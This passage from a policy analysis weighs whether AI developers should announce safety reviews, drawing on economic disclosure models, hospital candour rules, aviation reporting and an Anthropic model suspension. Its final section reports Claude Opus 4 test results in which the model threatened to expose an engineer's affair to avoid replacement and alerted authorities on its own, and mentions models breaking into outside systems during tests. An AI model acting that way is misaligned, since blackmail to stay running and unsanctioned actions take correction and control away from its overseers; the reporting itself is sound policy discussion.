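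A price from June would be more useful. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions mentions a reported decline in Anthropic's pre-listing shares on 15 June, the first Monday after the suspension, but gives no figure, which is too little to support a conclusion.

#### Forecasts

Six days after the suspension, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, updated its estimates for Anthropic in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It lowered the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days after listing, which it gave a 10% chance of being too high, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Its central estimate rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, because SpaceX had just listed at a high price, which was unrelated to the suspension.

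When the government lifted its order, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. FutureSearch therefore thought that the suspension had made bad outcomes more likely without changing the most likely one, and that most of the damage was reversible. These figures are one forecaster's estimates, not market prices, and the central forecast for the listing date was about four weeks later than the actual date.

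If the forecast was roughly right, it is mildly encouraging evidence for closing reviews publicly, because the order ended as publicly as it began. But the comparison is limited because customers also regained access to the model that week, and a review notice would not have interrupted their access.

#### Opinions and anecdotes

David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group thought that Amazon, which also sells its own models, would not suffer much if the leading developer ran into trouble. Semafor said that it is hard to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product is off the market.

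These are all predictions or interpretations, and none documents a customer leaving because of the suspension. Roytburg reports only one large move, by the Department of War, but it followed the earlier dispute over military uses.

Some customers and experts took Anthropic's side. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that described the disputed ability as normal for any model that writes secure code. One signer, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so taking the models offline hurts defenders as well as attackers. A review notice could do a little of the same damage if it frightened a company into stopping its own security checks, as the 1995 warning frightened some women into stopping the pill.

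A review notice leaves the model running, so it should drive away fewer customers than a suspension does. The number of customers who left Anthropic because of the suspension would be a rough upper limit on this harm, but that number does not seem to be public.

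## Whether a duty to tell users would make developers investigate less

A developer that has to announce its safety reviews can avoid the announcement by not opening any. If enough developers did that, the duty would leave users with fewer warnings and with models that nobody had checked.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to open a safety review that costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cost it $50 million. The expected benefit is $5 million, so the developer investigates and gains $4 million on average. If it also has to announce the review, and loses $6 million in business as a result, the total cost rises to $7 million, which is more than the expected benefit. The developer then doesn't investigate, so users receive no notice and any fault stays in the model.

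With these numbers, the developer stops investigating once an announcement costs more than $4 million. That threshold would be lower if other people bore part of the harm. If clinics and patients bore $30 million of the $50 million, the review would save the developer only $2 million, and an announcement costing just over $1 million would deter it.

### What the economic models show

Economists have worried for decades that a duty to disclose could discourage investigation. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, trace the idea to an informal suggestion by Kronman in 1978. They also cite a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite on firms that can learn about their products for free. Such a firm saves no money by not testing, so any reluctance to test has to come from what it might be forced to reveal.

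In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product does. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a firm hiding a bad result from one that never tested. A firm with a very dangerous product therefore loses less by staying silent than by disclosing what it found.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects testing. Suppose a million people value a product at anywhere from $0 to $10, spread evenly, and it costs nothing to make. The product is equally likely to do each buyer no harm or $4 worth of harm. The firm charges whatever price earns it the most.

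- If firms must publish, buyers assume that an untested product does $2 of harm on average, and its maker earns $1.6 million. A good result raises this to $2.5 million and a bad one lowers it to $0.9 million, for an average of $1.7 million. Testing is worth $100,000 to the firm.
- If firms may stay silent and half of them test, buyers assume that silence means about $2.67 of harm. A silent firm earns about $1.34 million whether or not it has tested. A firm that tests earns $2.5 million half the time and $1.34 million otherwise, so testing is worth about $580,000.

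A firm would therefore run a $300,000 test only if it could hide the result. In this example, the information is worth at most $200,000 to the firm and its customers together, so the test would waste money. When firms can hide results, the public also sees only the good ones. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either allowing secrecy or requiring disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that shows which.

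Other economic models differ on which rule is best. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that compulsory disclosure is no longer the best rule if sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers usually know more than their users at that point, because they have the logs and the complaints.

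Liability can remove much of the conflict. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two rules have the same effect if a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, because buyers expect compensation and stop worrying about the risk. If buyers can take precautions, the firm may even want to publish bad news, since their precautions reduce what it has to pay. The developer of the clinic's model would then have a financial reason to get receptionists to read messages about chest pain. That reason is weaker under current law, since many of the people who lose money or time could not get compensation from the developer.

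These models are mostly about publishing results, whereas a review notice reveals that a developer is investigating. That could put more pressure on the developer than the models suggest. Without a notice, customers might think a silent developer had never tested, but if they know it has investigated, they will probably take its silence to mean that it found something bad.

Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2022) compares hidden testing with testing that others can observe. One person decides whether to withdraw a product, and a less cautious person tests it. The tester benefits from hiding the tests only if the decision-maker is already fairly inclined to keep the product, and in some of those cases hiding them makes both better off. Customers who rely on a model are probably inclined to keep it, so this gives some support for letting developers investigate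 without telling them.

### Changing what triggers a notice

The hypothetical developer stopped investigating because its decision to investigate triggered the announcement. Other rules would change its calculation, and the table gives its average costs in each case, assuming that a review always catches any fault.

| Rule | Cost if it investigates | Cost if it does not | Does it investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
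| No duty to announce | $1 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Announce every review | $7 million | $5 million | No |
| Announce after an outside event, whether or not there is a review | $7 million | $11 million | Yes |
| Announce every review; pay $30 million if a fault it never looked for comes to light | $7 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Announce every review, but notices are so common that each costs $500,000 | $1.5 million | $5 million | Yes |

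#### Outside events

An outside event could be a regulator opening an inquiry, or ten clinics reporting the same error within a month. The developer then loses $6 million in business whether or not it investigates, so it may as well find out whether the fault is real. Some AI laws already require developers to report to the authorities after outside events such as serious incidents.

The developer could still try to keep the count of complaints down, for instance by hiding the complaint form or filing complaints as "feedback". This would be harder if clinics could complain to an outside body, as American drivers can to NHTSA. The threshold would also have to rise with the number of users, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might get ten similar complaints within a few hours.

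A rule like this doesn't cover a fault that only the developer has noticed. The developer could investigate it without telling anyone until it reached a finding. Users would lose some early warnings, but the developer would have no reason to avoid investigating.

#### Penalties for not looking

A penalty has to be large because it applies only if there was a fault. Announcing and investigating costs the hypothetical developer $2 million more than doing nothing. With a 10% chance of a fault, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million even if the authorities always imposed it when there was one. Peloton paid about $16 million for reporting its treadmill's dangers late, and California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million per violation.

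Authorities would also have to prove what the developer knew and when. Polinsky and Shavell point out that governments can do this better than private auditors because governments can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

#### Compulsory testing

If the law requires a test, a developer can't avoid bad news by skipping it, and customers have no reason to infer anything from the fact that it is testing. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make firms publish what they learn.

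No government can require a test for every risk. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A regulator could similarly require developers to test whether a medical model recognises "I have chest pain", but not think to require a test with "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing".

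#### Frequent notices

If every developer announced reviews every week, customers would probably react less to each one, and developers would have less to lose by investigating. But frequent notices are also less useful. The business that needed $15,000 to prepare a substitute model did better to ignore them. A developer could partly avoid this problem by listing every review on a public page and sending messages only about the serious ones.

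### Hospitals that told patients about their errors

Hospitals have long feared that telling patients about mistakes would bring lawsuits, which would give staff a reason not to report mistakes. From July 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals nonetheless responded to claims by admitting fault and offering compensation whenever an internal investigation found an error. If it found none, they explained why and defended the claim. By February 2003 they had combined the programme with their patient safety work, and their risk managers were also investigating injuries that staff reported.

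Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared claims before July 2001 with claims after February 2003:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Average cost of a lawsuit (here "after" starts in July 2001) | $405,921 | $228,308 |

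The hospitals' total liability costs fell by about 59% relative to their revenue. Other researchers had earlier concluded from a model that disclosure might increase such costs.

The number of incidents that staff reported is more relevant here, because it gives some idea of how hard the hospitals were looking. Reports rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though staff knew that a report could lead to a disclosure. Disclosure clearly didn't stop people from reporting, but the programme can't explain the whole rise, because reports had already grown from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000.

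Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years of the study. The hospitals also offered money along with disclosure, so the results may not apply to an organisation that only discloses. They usually settled in their own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. Staff therefore had less to fear from reporting than staff at many other hospitals.

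The programme also differs from a public review notice because the hospitals told the patient concerned, usually after reaching a conclusion, and did not announce to future patients that they were investigating a surgeon. Michigan's experience is good evidence that the fear of lawsuits can be exaggerated, but it doesn't show how much business an AI developer would lose by announcing a review.

#### England's duty of candour

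England made disclosure compulsory for NHS trusts in 2014, and later for other health and care providers. The duty applies when something unintended or unexpected happens during care and, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, has caused or might cause at least moderate harm. The provider must tell the patient or family in person, apologise, explain what it knows so far and say what further enquiries it will make. This is fairly similar to telling users that an AI system is under review, because the patient or family is told before the enquiries are finished.

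The incident itself triggers a hospital's duty of candour, so the hospital can't escape the duty by declining to investigate. But somebody has to decide whether the incident qualifies. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024), only 21% of respondents thought that providers correctly categorised and recorded such incidents, and 23% thought that providers complied correctly with the duty. Among health and care professionals, 39% thought that providers complied correctly, compared with 4% of patients.

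Respondents blamed staff fears that an apology would admit liability and unclear terms such as "moderate harm", among other things. Some alleged deliberate cover-ups. The survey received only 261 responses, from people who chose to reply, in a country with about 600 million NHS patient contacts a year. It can't show how often the duty fails or whether hospitals investigated more before it existed. It does suggest that providers can weaken a disclosure rule without investigating less, by deciding that fewer incidents fall under it.

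The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Broken trust* also reports that trusts were still failing in the duty nearly a decade after it began. A public inquiry found a worse failure at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where newborn babies died in 2015 and 2016. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) accepts that the trust failed in its duty of candour and did not keep parents up to date with investigations under way. The hospital did investigate, but it kept the parents uninformed for years. An AI developer under a duty that nobody enforces might likewise investigate without telling users.

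The British government still wants more candour from public officials, and in July 2026 the House of Commons was due to approve a bill that would require them to tell the truth about public tragedies (Lawless, 2026, *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The bill covers the intelligence services but gives them a "secure process" for information that could affect national security. An AI law could make a similar exception for reviews of security flaws.

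### Confidential reporting in aviation

Some safety investigators promise to keep what staff tell them confidential, which British healthcare calls a "safe space". Beaumont (2026), in *The conflict between the safe space and duty of candour*, argues that this promise conflicts with the duty to be open with patients, and that investigators have to balance the two. Aviation reduces the conflict by publishing the hazard without identifying who made the mistake.

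In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, puts many of the reports in a public database, and alerts people who can fix urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

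Pilots and other aviation workers have since filed well over a million reports. Nobody knows how many they would have filed without the protection, but the scheme at least shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when doing so is safe for them.

An AI developer could copy this fairly easily. An engineer who finds that the clinic's model underrates chest pain should be able to report it without risking a bonus or a job, and the notice to clinics can leave out the engineer's name. The developer would still risk losing $6 million in business, because the notice has to name the model for clinics to know whether it concerns them.

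### The backlash against Anthropic in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page report on its safety tests, and saw how people react when a developer publishes an unflattering result. In one test, the model worked at a made-up company and read emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It frequently threatened to expose the affair if the company went ahead. In another test, it alerted the authorities when it thought it was being used unethically.

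Headlines said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Critics on social media said the results made people distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought other companies would probably disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic hoped for the opposite, and its product lead, Michael Gerstenhaber, told her that the company was putting pressure on all the labs to improve by sharing its safety standards.

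Goldman's examples of secrecy can't be a response to the backlash, because they came before it. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. In May, OpenAI opened a public page about its safety tests, which was a move toward openness.

Anthropic evidently kept publishing bad news. In 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, although the affected organisations might have made that public anyway. Its business also kept growing, so the backlash can't have been ruinous. Neither fact shows how its competitors reacted. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard doesn't either, because they scored the nine developers only once, so it can't show change over time.

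A developer that publishes less about safety might still test as much as before, because it needs to know what its models do. Outsiders can count its safety reports and see whether they get shorter or later, but they can't see a test it decided not to run. Publishing less would be bad for users, but they would still benefit from any fixes the developer made.

The backlash is a better argument against voluntary disclosure than against a general duty to disclose. Anthropic chose to publish its result, while a competitor that had seen the same behaviour in its own model could avoid similar headlines by keeping quiet. If every developer had been required to publish results from the same test, readers could have compared them, and the competitor would have lost that advantage.
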